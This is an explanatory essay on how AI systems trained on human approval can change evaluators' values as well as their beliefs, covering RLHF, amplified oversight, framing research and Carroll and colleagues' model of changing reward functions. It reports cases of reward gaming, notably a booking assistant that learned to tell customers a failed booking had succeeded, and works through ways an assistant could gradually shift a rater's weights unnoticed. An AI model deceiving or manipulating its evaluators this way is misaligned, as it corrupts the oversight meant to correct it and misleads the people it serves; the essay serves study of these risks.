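# Persuasion that changes an evaluator's values rather than beliefs

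## Judging persuasion by whether it makes an evaluator more accurate

In AI development, an evaluator is a person whose ratings, choices or approval a developer uses to train or judge a system. The system's output often comes with an explanation, which can change the rating by changing what the evaluator believes or what they care about. A change in what they care about is harder to deal with. The common tests for telling honest explanation from manipulation check whether the person ended up better informed, or closer to the verdict they would have reached with full information. Both tests are based on the assumption that the person cares about the same things as before.

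### Why people rate AI systems

A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, and a developer can train a model directly on the result. A helpful answer to a vague question has no such check, so developers ask people to judge it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see several of the model's answers and say which they prefer. This is easier than writing example answers for the model to imitate, which is slow and expensive, and a good example alone doesn't show how much worse a different answer would be. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' preferences, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

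Ordinary users can be evaluators, as paid raters are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note a growing interest in training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This feedback is free for the developer, fits the commercial aim of keeping users satisfied, and could help a system adapt to each person.

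RLHF relies on judging work being easier than doing it, but this isn't enough when the work is long or difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted, and training requires many such judgments. The proposed remedy, called amplified oversight, is to have AI help with the judging. In a simple version, a second system looks for flaws in the contract and points to a few lines, so the human only has to judge those lines. In a more elaborate version, called debate, two copies of an AI system attack each other's answers in front of a human judge. There is some evidence that the simple version works, since raters who had help from a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than raters without it.

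AI systems are supposed to influence evaluators, since a critique that never changed a verdict would be useless. But the form of the help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI fact-checking assistant made people more accurate, but that they relied on it too heavily when it displayed its own explanation, label and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. *REALab* (2020), a DeepMind work on simulated environments for studying influence over feedback, assumes that a system can influence any feedback mechanism it learns from. If so, a developer can't ask for an uninfluenced evaluator and needs some way to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

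### An honest explanation and a case of tampering

Suppose a lawyer is about to approve the long contract. The assisting system directs her to a clause on page 1,140 that lets the supplier end the contract without notice, although her client asked for a fixed term. She reads the clause, confirms this, and withdraws her approval. The system changed her verdict by pointing out a real flaw that she could check for herself.

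Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on feedback from other language models that played the part of users. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant, and the booking tool returned an error that the customer could not see. Customers tended to give bad ratings when they were told about the failure. During training, the assistant learned to tell customers that the booking had gone through, and its ratings rose even though no ticket had been booked.

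Feedback tampering is when an AI system gets better ratings by changing the person who rates instead of improving the work. Everitt and Hutter (2019) gave an early description of it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, as manipulating the user into giving feedback that raises the system's reward without making the user better off. Williams and colleagues call their case "feedback gaming" because they would reserve "tampering" for deeper, longer-lasting influence, such as a change in someone's preferences or values. Everitt and Hutter's description is broad enough to cover both, which is useful because in both cases the rating went up through an effect on the evaluator's mind.

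Persuasion that makes an evaluator less accurate may be hard to recognise by how it reads. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of a set of news headlines and trivia statements. One headline falsely claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had announced no such event, while the deceptive one supported the headline with details of a bus tour and its stops. Across the whole set, the honest and deceptive explanations did not differ measurably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

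The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", then saw the AI system's feedback and could revise their ratings. Some got only a "true" or "false" label, and others also got reasons. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, and they raised belief in false headlines more than a wrong label without reasons did. GPT-3 is now an old model, and the researchers filtered its output for quality, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But whether people ended up closer to the truth, rather than polish or persuasive force, separated the good explanations from the bad.

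### Beliefs and values

A belief is what a person takes to be true. The booking assistant's customer believes that her flight leaves at nine, which can be checked against the airline's timetable. A value is what a person cares about, and how much. The customer cares about both a low fare and arriving early, but she gives one more weight than the other, and no timetable could show that she has the weights wrong.

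Values can be instrumental or final. Our traveller wants to arrive early because her sister's wedding starts at noon. Arriving early has instrumental value for her, because she cares about it for what it brings about. Being at the wedding has final value, because she cares about that for its own sake. (If she wanted to be there only to please her mother, the wedding would have instrumental value too, and we would have to look further for the final value.) If she now learns that the wedding starts at six in the evening, she no longer wants the early flight, but only her beliefs have changed, not what she finally cares about.

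Instrumental values change with beliefs in this way, so a person who says she no longer wants something may only have learned a fact. A test for manipulation that holds someone's values fixed is therefore best read as fixing their final values and letting their instrumental values adjust as their beliefs improve. Both of the tests below depend on separating beliefs from values this cleanly, and whether that is possible is disputed.

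### Two criteria for legitimate persuasion

Under the accuracy criterion, persuasion is legitimate if it makes the evaluator's beliefs more accurate. The critique is legitimate because it replaces the lawyer's false belief about the contract with a true one. The assistant's message is not, since the traveller had no belief about her ticket and the message gave her a false one.

The accuracy criterion is attractive partly because it depends on how accurate the person ends up being, which one can often check. The alternative is to look at how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this, treating manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy, and rational persuasion as influence that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. This distinction captures something important,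 but it requires a view about what counts as subverting someone's autonomy, and perhaps about what a language model does deliberately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The accuracy criterion avoids much of this disagreement, and it doesn't require the developer to say what the evaluator ought to want.

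Researchers who test debate already use something like this accuracy criterion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among those who heard a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard from a single AI adviser, a set-up known as consultancy. By the accuracy criterion, debate was on average a good influence and consultancy a slightly bad one, and researchers could establish this without inspecting the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports substantial gains for human judges. Its explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds.

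Still, the developer collects a verdict from an evaluator, and more true beliefs do not guarantee a better verdict. Suppose the assisting system had told the lawyer twenty true and reassuring things about the contract but left out the clause on page 1,140. She would know more than before but be more confident in the wrong answer.

The informed-judgment criterion counts persuasion as legitimate if it moves a person's actual verdict towards their informed judgment, which is the verdict they would reach with all relevant true beliefs and a given set of values. The twenty reassuring truths fail because they push the lawyer towards signing a contract she would reject if she knew everything relevant. The pointer to the clause passes because it moves her towards rejecting the contract, even though it teaches her only one thing.

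Amplified oversight is based on an ideal of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the target as feedback as good as the human could give if they understood all the reasons behind the system's output and could reflect on the decision without limit. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more formal version, in which one amplifies the human, for instance by giving them access to the AI system's own understanding of what happened, until their feedback is accurate and no longer leaves their values ambiguous.

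I think the appeal here is easy to see, even for someone who distrusts idealised observers.

An evaluator's verdict is accurate if it matches the one they would reach with full knowledge, whatever the developer or the AI system would conclude. The evaluator doesn't need to learn everything the system knows to get there, which would be infeasible for a contract of several thousand pages, let alone for work beyond any human expert.

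### What both criteria hold constant

Someone with beliefs *b* and values *v* reaches the verdict J(*b*, *v*) on a piece of work. Their informed judgment is J(*t*, *v*), the verdict they would reach with the same values and all the relevant true beliefs, *t*.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work with a model that fits this scheme closely. Their evaluator does not see the whole course of events *s*, only some observations *o*. From these the evaluator forms a belief B(*s* | *o*), the probability that *s* is what really happened. G(*s*) is how good that course of events would be by the evaluator's own lights. The evaluator scores what they saw by the expected value

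Σₛ B(*s* | *o*) · G(*s*)

and, given two pieces of work to compare, tends to choose the one with the higher score, more reliably the larger the difference. B does the job of *b* here, and G does the job of *v*. For an evaluator who knows exactly what happened, all the probability falls on the actual *s*, and the sum shrinks to G(*s*), the informed judgment.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user will never see them. If the installation fails but the log looks clean, a user who takes a clean log as a sign of success gives a higher score than the outcome deserves. They call this excess the overestimation error. Telling the user about the failure removes the error by correcting the user's beliefs, B. The user's values, G, don't change, because Lang and colleagues assume "a single human evaluator with fixed reward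 function".

Both criteria share that assumption. If an explanation moves the evaluator's beliefs from *b*₀ to *b*₁, the accuracy criterion requires *b*₁ to be closer to *t* than *b*₀ was. Values do not appear in this criterion, so a change in them could not affect the result. The informed-judgment criterion requires J(*b*₁, *v*) to be closer to J(*t*, *v*) than J(*b*₀, *v*) was. It includes values, but every term uses the same *v*, so only beliefs vary.

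Treating G as fixed is harmless when only facts are in dispute. Everyone who wants to fly will rate the booking the same way once they know whether the ticket exists. The COVID-19 experiment is another example, because the same answers counted as correct for all judges. After debate, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among judges with mainstream views on the pandemic and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptical judges. Lang and colleagues also defend the fixed G on the grounds that evaluators sometimes follow a written policy or constitution set by the developer. If an evaluator applies those rules faithfully, changes in their own values won't affect their ratings.

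Evaluators also often judge advice, plans and summaries of political disputes, where two people who agree on all the facts may still want different things. Amplified oversight keeps humans involved partly so that their values influence the result. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that it is unrealistic to assume static preferences, because people's preferences change and AI systems can be among the causes.

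The booking assistant offers a small example. After the tool failed, it did not always claim success, and sometimes asked whether the customer was sure about going to New York in such weather. That may have been a true remark about the weather that affected only her beliefs. But it might also have made her care less about the trip, which would leave her little reason to mark the assistant down for a missing ticket. If the same conversation brings her beliefs closer to *t* and also changes her *v*, it is unclear what her verdict should be getting closer to.

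## How a change of values moves the standard

Suppose an AI system has drafted two plans for handling a city's benefits records, and an official has to rate them. She cares about how much money a plan saves and how well it protects people's privacy. Out of ten, Plan A scores 8 on savings and 3 on privacy, while Plan B scores 4 on savings and 8 on privacy. We can treat these scores as facts that an auditor could check.

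Her values are the weights she gives to the two features, 0.4 for savings and 0.6 for privacy. To rate a plan, she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

Plan A: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0

Plan B: 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4

Hardly anyone does this on paper, but the weights are a convenient summary of how much of one thing a person would give up for another. The sums use the true scores and leave out nothing relevant, so her informed judgment favours B by 1.4 points.

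### Correcting a belief

In the first case, the official has a fact wrong. She thinks the contractor in plan A will delete its copies of the records after a month, so she believes A scores 7 on privacy. A's total is then 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4, and she approves it over B. The system truthfully explains that the contractor may keep the copies forever. She checks the clause, lowers A's privacy score to 3, and switches to B.

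The explanation satisfies the accuracy criterion because it replaced a false belief with a true one. It also satisfies the informed-judgment criterion because it eliminated a 2.4-point error in her verdict. She had put A ahead by 1.0, but with full information she would have put B ahead by 1.4.

### Shifting the weights

Now suppose that the official knows everything relevant from the start, and that savings and privacy both matter to her for their own sake. She talks the plans over with the system, which tells her nothing false and no fact she didn't already know. By the end of the conversation, she cares more about savings and less about privacy, with weights of 0.8 for savings and 0.2 for privacy.

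Plan A: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0

Plan B: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8

The evaluator chose B before the conversation and A after it. Her beliefs were true both times, so the accuracy criterion gives no grounds for objecting to the change. A fully informed person with her original weights would also have chosen B, and one with her new weights would also choose A, so her verdict matched her informed judgment both times.

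| Situation | Weights (savings, privacy) | A's privacy score, as she believes it | Score of A | Score of B | Her choice | Informed choice at these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about A | 0.4, 0.6 | 7 | 7.4 | 6.4 | A | B |
| True beliefs, original weights | 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | B | B |
| True beliefs, new weights | 0.8, 0.2 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.8 | A | A |

A defender of the two criteria could reply that both require an improvement, and this conversation brought none. But suppose the official begins with her false belief about the contractor, and the system corrects it in the same conversation that shifts her weights. She moves from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Her beliefs are more accurate, and her verdict, which used to differ from her informed judgment, now matches it. Yet the correction alone would have led her to B, and she still approves A. Someone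 who watched only her choices would think nothing had happened, and even someone who saw the final scores couldn't tell whether her weights or her beliefs had produced them.

The informed judgment J(*t*, *v*) depends on the official's values, and she now has two sets, *v*₀ from before the conversation and *v*₁ from after it. That gives two informed judgments to compare her with. The conversation told her nothing new, but it moved her from putting B ahead by 1.4 points to putting A ahead by 2.2. By her old weights, this took her from exactly right to wrong by 3.6 points, and by her new weights it did the reverse. If we judge each verdict by the weights she had at the time, she was never wrong. The same conversation can therefore count as harmful, helpful or neutral, depending on which weights we use, and full information about the plans doesn't settle the choice. A developer could decide always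 to use the old weights, but would then need a reason for trusting them more than the new ones.

A overtakes B before the weight on savings reaches 0.8. If *w* is the weight on savings and 1 − *w* is the weight on privacy, A scores 3 + 5*w* and B scores 8 − 4*w*, so they tie when *w* is 5/9, or about 0.56. At a weight of 0.6, which many people would regard as a small change of emphasis, A wins by 6.0 to 5.6.

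A change of weights can change which option comes out ahead only when each option is better at something, as is usually the case with plans and policies. If plan B had been better on both savings and privacy, no positive weights would have put A ahead, and only a false belief could have led the official to approve it.

### Making one consideration salient

The best-studied way to change how much weight someone gives their values is to draw attention to one of them. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley tested this in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997) by showing participants one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist organisation. One story presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for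 the Klan than those who watched the public order story.

Nelson and colleagues found that which story people saw affected how important they thought public order was, and that this accounted for the effect on tolerance. They also tested whether a story makes an idea easier to call to mind, so that viewers then judge by that idea. But the two stories made no difference to how readily people thought of free speech relative to public order. A second experiment, which presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service, gave the same results.

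The viewers were in much the same position as the official. Allowing the rally protects free speech but puts public order at risk, so a person's verdict depends on how much weight they give each value. Either story could change those weights without containing a false statement, because a Klan rally does raise both concerns.

Whether this was manipulation depends on the definition, and Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, reviews several. By one of them, a politician or news outlet manipulates people if it leaves them with different preferences from those they would have had with the best available information. This is nearly the informed-judgment criterion, and Druckman points out that it is hard to apply because it depends on what people would have preferred in circumstances that nobody has properly defined. He instead looks at how the influence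 works. If people automatically followed whatever frame they had heard last, they would have little defence against anyone who wanted to steer them.

The idea that they do so comes largely from experiments in social psychology. In a well-known one, participants memorised either flattering words such as "adventurous" or unflattering ones such as "reckless". Then, in what they took to be a separate study, they read about a man who had driven in a demolition derby and judged him in line with the words they had memorised. Druckman notes that nobody in this experiment heard a speaker argue for looking at an issue in a certain way, so it isn't direct evidence about framing. He argues that people in the Klan experiments consciously considered which concern was more important. Someone who comes to think that public safety outweighs free speech in this case has a considered preference, which isn't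 a sign of incompetence.

This seems a good defence of the viewers, but a weaker one of whoever picks the story. People who thought sincerely about the question still reached different conclusions depending on which story the experimenters had shown them, and an AI system that talks to an evaluator is in the experimenters' position. A reminder must sometimes only restore weight to a value the person had neglected, but we can't tell from the experiment which group of viewers, if either, was closer to its own settled view of the Klan's rights.

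Wording can also influence a choice when the content stays the same, which is different from a change in weights. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the safe programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When told that 400 people would die under the safe programme, 78% chose the gamble. As Druckman says of a similar case, it would make no sense to explain this by a change in what people find important, since nobody thinks that avoiding 5% unemployment matters more than securing 95% employment.

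These purely verbal effects are also fragile. In one of Druckman's own experiments with the same disease problem, 68% of participants chose the safe programme when the description gave lives saved and 24% when it gave deaths. But when the safe programme carried the name of the participant's own political party, the figures were 74% and 59%. He also reports that such effects tend to disappear when people have to give a reason for their decision. A developer might therefore ask evaluators to write down their reasons, which would probably help against tricks of wording but would do little about a shift in weights. The official can still give a good reason for choosing A, that the savings are large and savings matter a great deal.

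Emphasizing one consideration doesn't always work. Druckman describes an experiment on the 1992 Los Angeles riots in which people without racial prejudice rejected a news article that blamed the rioters as individuals, and their views became more liberal instead. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on framing in language and concluded that framing is powerful but its effects are not inevitable, since people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

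*Framing and Deliberation* adds that in nearly all of the experiments, people received a single frame and then gave their opinion, without a chance to talk to anyone or hear another side. Real politics is seldom like that, so the experiments may overstate how easily a frame changes public opinion. But an evaluator alone with one AI assistant is rather like a participant in these experiments, because she hears one frame and gives her rating soon afterwards. Even if the new weights lasted only an hour, the developer would have collected the rating by then. Unlike a news story, an assistant can also notice that a frame has failed and try a different one.

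### Appealing to a principle the person already holds

Sometimes a speaker changes a verdict by connecting the question to a principle that the person accepts but hadn't applied to it. An old survey experiment, which Druckman recounts, did this with the order of two questions. Interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let reporters from communist newspapers abroad come in and send home the news as they saw it. Of those asked this question by itself, 36% said yes, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters on the same terms.

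The usual interpretation is that people who were asked the question by itself went by their feelings about America and communism, while people who were asked the other question first saw fairness between the two sides as relevant and gave it more weight. The interviewers brought this about only by asking a question, without making any statement, true or false.

Many people would call this a good change because it made the respondents' answers more consistent with something they already believed in. But the informed-judgment criterion can't be the reason for calling it good, because the respondents learned nothing about reporters or Russia. Fairness changed in importance to them relative to their other concerns, and a full list of the facts doesn't include how important fairness is to someone.

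Most people also have several principles, and these often conflict. The system could remind the official that she has always said public money belongs to the taxpayers, and she might then give savings a weight of 0.8. It could as truthfully remind her of her view that nobody should have to give up their privacy to get help from the state, and she might then give privacy even more than her original 0.6. Both reminders would be sincere appeals to something she believes, so her own principles don't settle what she approves. That depends partly on which of them the system mentions. (A speaker can get a similar effect from a single word, by calling plan A the "responsible" one, a device related to what the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a persuasive definition.)

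### Repeated approval

Suppose the official rates new plans every week. The assistant responds warmly when she prefers the cheaper plan, perhaps by calling it a careful use of public money, and more coolly when she doesn't. She likes to think of herself as careful, so she starts looking for savings and eventually cares about them more than she used to. The assistant can cause this change without saying anything false, because the cheaper plan may well be a careful use of public money, and much of what makes approval pleasant is its tone.

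A change of this kind would be hard to notice as it happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the weight on savings rises by 0.02 each week. After seven weeks the weight is 0.54, and the official would still prefer plan B, by 5.84 to 5.70. After eight weeks it is 0.56, and she would prefer plan A, by 5.80 to 5.76. Anyone who compared her values from one week to the next would find only a tiny difference. Each week, her verdict would also match that of a fully informed person with her weights at the time.

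Approval often brings a false belief with it. The official may take the assistant's warmth as a sign that she has judged well, when the assistant would have been just as warm about any cheap plan, however bad. The accuracy criterion gives a reason to object to this false belief, but correcting it wouldn't necessarily undo the change in what she cares about. The change also doesn't depend on the mistake, because people can enjoy approval that they know is automatic. Experiments with a single news story can't show how strong such an effect would be over weeks or months. Studies of people who talk to chatbots repeatedly could measure it better.

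### Guided new experience

Experience can also change what people care about. The assistant might suggest that the official spend a month using an app that shares her location and purchases with her colleagues. Nothing bad happens, and by the end of the month she no longer minds the sharing and finds it harder to see why the people in the city's records should mind either. The assistant has told her nothing false, and little beyond the suggestion itself.

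The choice of experience matters in the same way as the choice of principle. If the assistant had suggested that she spend a few days with people whose medical records had leaked, she would probably have come back caring more about privacy. Both experiences would have been real, and she could have gone into either willingly.

The informed-judgment criterion has less clear implications for experience than for the other routes. During her month with the app, the official may have learned what it is like to live without much privacy. If this counts as a relevant true belief, she wasn't fully informed before, and part of the change in her verdict is an improvement. But a fully informed official would then also need to have had the other experience, and any others that bear on the matter. The weights she ended up with might depend on which experience came first or how long each lasted, in which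 case full information would not lead to a single verdict. If knowing what something is like doesn't count as a relevant belief, the month with the app changed only her weights, and the criterion gives no reason to object to it.

### New facts that change only instrumental value

The traveller stopped wanting an early flight only because of a new fact about the wedding, and the official's wants can change in the same way. Suppose she cares about savings only because the city spends some of the money on clinics, and she believes that half of every pound saved goes to them. Her final values are clinic funding, with a weight of 0.8, and privacy, with a weight of 0.6. (The weights don't add up to one, but only their ratio affects which plan wins.) Savings then have an instrumental weight of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The plans score 5.0 and 6.4, as they did at the start, so she prefers B.

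The system now tells her that every pound saved goes to the clinics, and this is true. The instrumental weight of savings rises to 0.8 × 1, which is 0.8:

Plan A: 0.8 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 8.2

Plan B: 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.0

She switches to A, and the weight she gives to savings has doubled, as it did in the conversation that changed her values. But she cares about clinics and privacy as much as before. Her informed judgment favoured A all along, because full information would have included where the money goes. Learning this fact brought her actual verdict into line with her informed judgment. The persuasion therefore passes both criteria, as it should, though it would have failed both if the claim about the clinics had been false.

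Real messages often combine the two kinds of change. In another study that Druckman discusses, people tended to support more government spending on the poor when it was described as helping poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when it was described as leading to higher taxes. Each description mentions a consequence of the policy, so a person who hadn't thought about taxes may have changed her mind because she now expected to pay more, while her final values stayed the same. The Klan experiments might be explained in a similar way, since a story about disorder could lead viewers to expect more trouble at the next rally. Public order also became more important to the viewers, which is some evidence that changed expectations aren't the whole explanation. But this evidence is limited, because people who expect trouble may well tell a researcher that order is important.

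## Why training on human approval can reward changing the human

The assistant that responded warmly to cheap plans could have changed the official's weights without anyone intending it. The best plan it could offer scored 6.4 by her original weights and 7.0 by her new ones. If a developer trains the assistant to earn high scores, replies that happen to move her weights towards savings will tend to raise its later scores, and training will make such replies more common.

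Carroll and colleagues point out that most training methods represent what a person wants by a single reward function that never changes. For example, *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to its users from their follow-up messages, represents each user's satisfaction by one hidden function, while noting that the user's goals may change. If they do change, the method still has to favour the person's earlier or later preferences. Which it favours depends on the details of the training, and usually nobody has thought about that choice.

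### A model in which the evaluator can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and the system receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon, *h*. The reward function stays the same throughout.

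Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- A, the actions open to the system
- Θ, the cognitive states that the person can be in
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
- R(*s*, *a*, *s*′ | θ), a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

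A cognitive state is everything in a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The official's two sets of weights would be two cognitive states. Each state has a reward function that covers everything that could happen, including what happens while the person is in a different state. So we can ask what the official thinks today of a plan that she would approve only after her weights had shifted.

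The model combines values and beliefs because the methods developers use to learn what people want can't reliably distinguish them. As a result, an incentive to change someone's cognitive state could be an incentive to deceive them, flatter them or change what they care about, and the mathematics doesn't distinguish between these. Carroll and colleagues find it odd to count a change of belief as a change in someone's reward function, and they think it important to model beliefs separately.

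To find out whether a change of cognitive state makes the system's task unclear, we can work out the best policy for each cognitive state the person could reach, using that state's reward function for every step. If one policy is best under all the reward functions, the system should presumably follow it. If there is no such policy, the problem is normatively ambiguous. The official's case is ambiguous because her original weights favour always drafting plan B and her new ones favour always drafting plan A. Measuring her reward functions better wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the model already assumes that we know them exactly.

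### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories puts him in an influenced cognitive state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His ratings are as follows.

| Bob's cognitive state | Rating if the system does nothing | Rating if it shows him conspiracy theories |
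|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

(The values for doing nothing come from an appendix, which gives them for an example about a personal trainer that is mathematically identical to Bob's.)

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants it always to show it, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

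Suppose a developer trains the system to maximise the total of Bob's ratings, each given in the cognitive state he is in at the time. If the system does nothing for *h* steps, it earns 10*h*. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, it earns −100 at first, because Bob is still in his natural state, and then 100 at each later step:

−100 + 100(*h* − 1) = 100*h* − 200

Over two steps, leaving Bob alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three steps, influencing him wins by 100 to 30, and over ten steps by 800 to 100. Influence therefore pays once the horizon exceeds two steps. (One appendix table has it paying from two steps for Bob but from three for the identical trainer example. The sums support three.)

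Becoming a conspiracy theorist presumably involves acquiring false beliefs, so what happens to Bob would violate the accuracy criterion. In the trainer example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired or leave her alone. She rates a nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once energised. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, at least sometimes. But the numbers are the same as Bob's, so no rule based only on states, actions and ratings can recommend nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone, and someone has to judge which version of each person to trust.

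A defender of adding up ratings might say that the system is right to influence Bob if influenced Bob really gets 100 points of satisfaction per step. But adding the ratings assumes that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth the same as 100 points from natural Bob, which is hard to establish. The defender might also say that natural Bob should have given a rating much lower than −100 if he knew how many steps would follow. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his ratings, and the two could go on making their ratings more extreme forever.

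They construct another case in which adding the ratings looks clearly wrong. In her original state, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her influenced state, she rates them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone in both states, so here the problem isn't normatively ambiguous. But over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence scores higher only because it raises all her ratings by 20. An assistant could likewise earn higher ratings by flattering a rater into a good mood, even if the rater disliked flattery throughout.

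### Ratings given during and after the influence

Bob's system was maximising real-time reward, which scores each step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step:

Σₜ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θₜ)

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work similarly. Their reward is usually a click or some other sign of engagement, and it reflects the user's preferences at that moment, including any influence from what the system has already shown them.

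Final reward instead scores every step by the cognitive state the person ends up in:

Σₜ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ | θₕ)

This is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives the system even more reason to influence Bob. With a horizon of a single step, showing him a conspiracy theory now earns 100, because Bob rates it after it has influenced him, whereas doing nothing earns 10. The −100 that natural Bob would have given it is not counted.

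Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to final reward because a rater reads one or two whole answers before stating a preference, and each answer can influence the rater during that reading. If we count each token (a word or part of a word) as a step, the rater judges every step from the cognitive state they are in after reading the answer. An answer could therefore win by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative.

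They admit that this stretches the idea of preference change, since it supposes that each extra token can alter what the rater prefers. It also requires every rater to start each comparison in the same cognitive state. If we instead count a whole reply as one step, the same training looks like a myopic objective, which maximises only the rating of the next reply. For the evaluator the difference may not matter much. They still give their verdict after reading, so a reply can gain by changing them before they choose. (Raters often judge conversations that someone else had with the system, in which case the direct incentive is to influence the rater, whatever happens to the user.)

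Other objectives, such as scoring everything by the person's initial reward function, try to remove this incentive, with problems of their own.

### When influence is certain to pay

We can say that a system influenced someone only if we know how they would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing, as the baseline. A system influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states they go through from what they would be under this baseline. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

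An incentive in this sense differs from a motive because it can exist even if influence is only a side effect. The paper gives the example of a system rewarded purely for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy for that system makes no use of the person, but if random behaviour happens to change people, the objective still counts as creating an incentive for influence.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives a condition under which real-time reward must create such an incentive. It assumes a finite world in which each action has a fully predictable result. The person has only two cognitive states and starts in the original one. The system can reach a situation in which a particular action permanently moves the person to the other state. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, then every best policy changes the person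 when the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a gain that the system receives at every step. In the example of the official, if she never returns to her original weights, the assistant gains 0.6 points a week by changing them, because A then earns 7.0 where B earned 6.4. If the assistant loses 3 points through lower scores while changing her weights, it makes up the loss in five weeks. A loss of 300 points would take 500 weeks to make up, but the assistant would still gain overall after that.

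These assumptions are strong, since real people have more than two cognitive states, respond unpredictably and often change back. Bob falls outside the theorem because he returns to his natural state as soon as the system does nothing, though the arithmetic in his case is similar. The theorem also gives no minimum horizon, and the horizon needed might be longer than any developer trains for. But the theorem doesn't require the system to tell the person anything false. The official's assistant satisfies the condition even though all the official's beliefs about the plans are true.

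### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

One response is to train systems over short horizons, which helps in some cases. If training never rewards a system over more than five steps, the system can't learn a ten-step strategy in training. A short horizon can also end before the reward gained from influence makes up for the reward lost by exerting it, as it does for Bob at two steps.

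Some influence raises reward immediately. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user real news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that considers only the next reward therefore chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the later losses and chooses news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Even a long-horizon system would show clickbait at the last step, when it has no later rewards to lose.

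But a longer horizon may also make other kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developer lengthens the horizon to eliminate clickbait. The system then learns to form addictive habits in users, which earns even more reward. Shortening the horizon again would bring back the clickbait. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one, so no general rule about horizon length can be right.

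A short horizon also protects only some people, depending on the values they start with. A myopic system would leave natural Bob alone. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, because influenced Bob gives the next one 100 points.

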